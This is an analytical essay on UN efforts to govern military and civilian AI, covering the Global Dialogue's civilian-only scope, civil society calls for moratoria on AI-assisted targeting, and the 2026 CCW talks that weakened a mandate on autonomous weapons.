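The co-chairs' main conclusions did not take up the request. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the persistent divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions weapons, military uses or bans. The omission of bans is harder to attribute to the mandate than the omission of military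 AI, because the co-chairs could have recorded calls to prohibit social scoring and police surveillance, which are civilian matters.

Aneja and Gupta wrote that the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was "largely missing from the Dialogue". They linked this to a wider reluctance to identify the companies and governments responsible for harm. The Dialogue's mandate is a simpler explanation for the absence of warfare. They also overstated the absence of surveillance, which Türk, Access Now and others raised in the human rights session.

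The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had released its *Preliminary Report* (2026) a few days before the meeting. Guterres drew three warnings from it, about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the erosion of truth. Sonia Livingstone, a Panel member, told the human rights session that the report treated human rights as a cross-cutting issue and documented harms to privacy, safety, equality and even the right to life. Neither Guterres nor Livingstone mentioned evidence about military AI when presenting the findings. Alvita Ottley, another member, said that researchers know a lot about how well AI models perform but very little about how they affect people's decisions. That gap also matters when AI informs an officer's decisions about a target list, but the Panel cannot study it in military settings.

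### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. The Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027.

Resolution 79/325 asks the new co-chairs, unlike their predecessors, to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Earlier drafts proposed weightier outcomes, with a separate resolution on AI governance in revision 3 and a negotiated declaration in revision 4. The consultations must take account of the summaries of previous Dialogues. Since the four areas of convergence from Geneva omit military AI, anyone who wants to include it will have to raise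 it again, and the civilian-only limit will still apply.

The common understandings will inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. States could then remove or narrow the limit, or at least define "non-military". Digital rights groups could ask for a definition without asking the Panel to study weapons. A definition would settle, for instance, whether the Panel may examine a police camera network that soldiers are using.

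## The UN talks on military AI and the demand for a treaty

The General Assembly started a separate process on military AI in December 2024. In resolution 79/239, it asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of states and others and to write a report focused on uses other than autonomous weapons. In 2025, it called in resolution 80/58 for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on the report's observations and conclusions. These took place from 15 to 17 June 2026.

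Joris and colleagues describe thirteen sessions, which began with what "AI in the military domain" means and moved on to nuclear weapons, cyber operations, unintended escalation and the gap in capacity between the major military powers and other states. The schedule allotted only one hour to proposals for rules. Governments from across the world's regions took part, but the United States and Israel, both prominent users of military AI, did not actively participate, and neither did most of the big technology companies that supply it. As a result, the states that knew most about how targeting software works in a war told the others very little. Delegates broadly agreed that they should meet again but not on what further meetings should produce, and they left that question to the Assembly's session that opened in September 2026.

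### The campaign's case for rules beyond weapons

Stop Killer Robots had answered the Secretary-General's call for views in 2025. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* starts from the claim that autonomous weapons, other military AI and automated decisions in civilian life are "all part of the same concerning picture". In each case, software processes data about people, and its output increasingly determines what happens to them.

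The campaign links decision support systems to autonomous weapons in two ways. An army could connect software that suggests targets to a drone that strikes whatever is on the list, and together they would be an autonomous weapon. If a person reviews the suggestions but approves nearly all of them, the campaign sees little difference from having no person there. It concludes that a weapons treaty is a critical part of the response but "may not be enough", and that states also need a "comprehensive and holistic" set of rules for armed conflict and civilian life, including further legal instruments.

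This argument is stronger where it links the two kinds of military software. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would give an army a reason to have an officer approve everything on the list and call the result decision support. The link to civilian life is weaker. A welfare office and an army may both rely on biased data, but a person who loses a benefit can appeal, and a rule strict enough for the army might be needlessly strict for the office. The campaign allows for this by saying that rules for weapons would need adapting for other tools. It does not say who should write the wider rules. Nor does it mention the Global Digital Compact or its civilian-only limit, although rules for both war and civilian life would have to go beyond that limit.

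### Why the campaigners reject voluntary principles

States have already adopted several sets of non-binding principles on military AI, including the American declaration of 2023 and the outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In its submission, Stop Killer Robots called the principles states had committed to so far "too weak and vague" to prevent civilian harm. It pointed to reports from Gaza, where Israeli personnel apparently approved large numbers of suggested targets quickly and with minimal checking. The campaign found it hard to see how such uses could meet the definition of responsible military AI in resolution 79/239.

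Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June exchanges, names the REAIM documents and objects to the language of "responsibility". Human Rights Watch fears that this abstract wording obscures the duties states already have and where they need new law. That danger is hard to demonstrate, because a declaration does not repeal existing law. States can also agree on voluntary principles sooner than on a treaty, and the United States has been willing to issue some while resisting binding rules. Human Rights Watch objects to principles that take the place of rules, but not to every voluntary measure, and it recommends that states develop common good practices for testing and legal review.

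The UN itself is still working on voluntary measures. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported in October that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research was about to launch a forum on military AI for governments, companies, academics and civil society. The institute is also preparing "practical, voluntary guidelines" for industry. Its head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, but said that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all funded the institute's new AI centre, but have evidently been less willing to accept obligations.

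### A moratorium or a halt

In the same briefing, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign's call for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argues that armies are adopting these systems before anyone has tested them properly, and that users tend to trust the output without being able to see how unreliable it is. It also objects to the speed of AI-assisted targeting. The British army said Project ASGARD, a prototype it tried out in Estonia in 2025, could cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours or days to minutes. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch contends that an army that has shortened its own time for checking cannot then use a lack of time as an excuse.

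The war in Iran prompted a broader demand. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* was signed by 137 organisations, including Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International, and by dozens of Google employees. Human Rights Watch and Privacy International did not sign. The statement cites reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, or about 40 an hour. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, since many teams can work at once and planners may have picked some targets long before the strikes. The signatories say that much remains unclear about AI's precise role.

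Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) supports a weapons treaty and calls for a moratorium. All these groups also want governments to disclose how they use AI in war, but their main demands differ.

| Group | On autonomous weapons | On AI in targeting | When the pause would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | A treaty to prohibit some and regulate others | A moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions | When rules, standards and guarantees are in place |
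| Human Rights Watch | A treaty to prohibit some and regulate others | The same moratorium, plus common testing practices and access to redress | When rules, standards and guarantees are in place |
| Privacy International | A binding instrument with bans and strict regulation | A moratorium on AI for the use of force, such as decision support; companies to stop supplying it | When international rules and effective safeguards are in place |
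| Signatories of the Access Now statement | No mention of a treaty | States to halt AI in targeting; companies to stop selling targeting systems | No condition given |

The wording of these demands could determine whether armies may use software that does not choose targets but warns an officer that a school stands next to one. The campaign's moratorium covers AI used "as the basis" of a targeting decision, so it would arguably allow the warning if the officer picked the target by other means. The joint statement asks states to halt AI tools "in the conduct of military targeting", which would seem to forbid it. A government could fairly object that this removes a protection for civilians. The signatories could reply that an officer who trusts the software may take the absence of a warning as proof that no school is there. Whether the tool saves lives depends on how often it misses a school,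 and armies publish little evidence on this.

The joint statement also calls on companies not to sell language models for military decision-making, even for non-lethal purposes, until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. Stop Killer Robots signed this statement and also issued its own, narrower call for a moratorium.

### What the treaty would contain

The campaign's treaty has a more settled design. Human Rights Watch (2022) set out its three parts:

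- a ban on autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- rules for all other autonomous weapons, to keep them under meaningful human control.

The first ban would cover, for example, a weapon that keeps learning after launch in ways its operator cannot foresee. The second would cover a drone that searches a district for people on a list, however accurate it is. A missile defence system would normally fall under the third part and could stay in service, with limits on what it may attack, where and for how long.

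The second ban would restrict armies the most, because it would protect enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets, as well as civilians from these weapons. Part of the justification is that sensors may not distinguish a fighter from a civilian or from someone trying to surrender. The rest is the dignity objection, which a government may not share. Negotiators would also have to define "target people", including whether a drone that attacks tanks and kills their crews is targeting people or vehicles.

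### The expert group's last session

The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument". Its final session began on 31 August and ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch found the resulting text good enough to start negotiations. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch did not list a ban on targeting people among the text's merits.

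Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier wording covered all international law. Removing the references to predictability and reliability weakens the standard of meaningful human control, because an operator can hardly control a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Privacy International and ARTICLE 19 have more reason to object to the other cuts, because without human rights law and the development stage, the text barely addresses where the training data came from.

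The number of supporters rose despite opposition. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. After the session it counted 76, including 70 of the 128 parties. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, so the supporters included enough parties to ask for one, though the conference would still have had to agree on a text. The supporters took their proposal to the convention's five-yearly Review Conference in November.

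### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the opening session of the Review Conference on 16 November in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and conducted the whole week informally.

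Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported support from a number of states equal to well over half the convention's membership, though some of the 98 may not belong to it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, and his account of who objected to what in the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told him.

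The proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". A new draft on Friday afternoon changed the protocol to a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Overnight this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both phrases, and by half past three states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions. Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message earlier in the week.

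The change of verb may matter less than the other two concessions, since states could elaborate a treaty as well as negotiate one. The word "instrument" leaves open whether the result will be legally binding, and the mandate no longer requires it to prohibit anything. Russia and the United States also keep their veto over any step towards a binding text.

Reactions varied with expectations. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument but still had to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, according to the Associated Press. Human Rights Watch called it disappointing, and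 Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' reading fits the text better, because after three years of work on the elements of an instrument, states gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument of uncertain legal force.

The outcome also meant that states missed Secretary-General Guterres's 2026 deadline, whether it was for finishing a treaty, as Stop Killer Robots understood it, or for starting negotiations, as the Associated Press described it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

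### Support in the General Assembly and a route outside the convention

General Assembly support for action on autonomous weapons is wide but has not grown. The United Nations recorded 166 votes for a resolution on these weapons in December 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee gave that year's text 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Fewer states want a binding treaty, and their number has risen slowly, from 90 in 2023 to 98 in November 2026 by the campaign's count. CCW members' willingness to begin negotiating changed more quickly in 2026.

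This group is large enough to write a treaty outside the CCW. The model is the Oslo Process, in which states that had given up on the CCW negotiated the 2008 convention on cluster munitions on their own. Rauf told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave if the CCW stays blocked, but that much depends on what it produces in 2027 and 2028. Løvold thinks they now have no alternative to leaving. Human Rights Watch reached a similar view in 2022, when it blamed the CCW's lack of progress on its members' differing aims, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and threats to civil society's participation. The new mandate has an end date, but the consensus rule remains.

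Armies may come to depend on these weapons if the treaty's supporters wait until 2028, but leaving the talks now also has a drawback. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International's list of the main opponents of negotiations: the United States, Russia, India and Israel. None of them would be likely to join a treaty written without them, and the supporters would be relying on stigma to influence their conduct.

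### One forum or several

The struggle over autonomous weapons bears on whether the UN should discuss military and civilian AI together. A Dutch ambassador has described these weapons as a small circle inside military AI, which is itself a circle inside AI as a whole. The image helps explain the case for keeping the discussions separate. Diplomats can work on autonomous weapons while accepting that they are part of a wider subject. They have also made the most progress there, with an agreed set of elements and 98 states in favour of a treaty, and a wider agenda could put that work at risk.

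A vote in November 2026 supports this view. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a General Assembly committee backed a text on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The European Union and the United States objected to the text. Yet three EU members, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven states that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. The countries that want a weapons treaty disagree about how the UN should govern AI in general, so a merged forum could split them. Taking on a new subject would also not by itself give the forum power to make binding rules.

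Joris and colleagues argue against governing military and civilian AI separately, first because armies share models and suppliers with civilian customers. Human Rights Watch gives an example from the war in Iran, where American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven targeting system with Claude, a general language model made by Anthropic, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. A rule about how a company tests such a model would affect both the civilian and military products.

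Joris and colleagues also attribute the neglect of human rights law at the June exchanges to the choice of host. The UN's disarmament office convened the exchanges, and most of the experts it invited specialized in humanitarian law. Officials from the UN human rights office spoke at side events instead. This is a good argument for inviting different people, but a weaker one for states needing a single forum, since a disarmament meeting could include human rights lawyers and there is no guarantee that a general AI meeting would.

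Stop Killer Robots and allied groups propose building on existing AI agreements, including the Global Digital Compact, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which they describe as still applicable to military AI. Human rights law does apply to armies, but the Compact is limited to the non-military domain, and Privacy International has itself complained that the other two exempt defence or national security. States could copy the provisions on transparency, accountability and oversight into a military text, but they would have to agree to do so because the existing AI agreements do not bind armies.

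The campaign and its digital rights allies emphasise different things, but their positions on this question are fairly close. Joris and colleagues want any future military process to include human rights experts and draw on the lessons of civilian AI governance, and they allow for special rules where war requires them. Stop Killer Robots wants states to consider autonomous weapons and other military AI "in dialogue", and asks for several legal instruments. Neither asks for one forum to handle everything. Separate negotiations on weapons are compatible with both positions, as long as states apply common rules to what military and civilian systems share, such as personal data, testing and the conduct of suppliers.

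Decision support systems are the hardest to fit into such an arrangement. States could add them to the weapons treaty, but nothing suggests that all 98 supporters would accept a moratorium on software that many armies already use. States could instead leave these systems to the informal exchanges, which have no power to adopt rules. Or the General Assembly could give a successor to those exchanges a mandate to draft rules, but its majority would have to want rules for targeting software, and so far it has sought them only for autonomous weapons.
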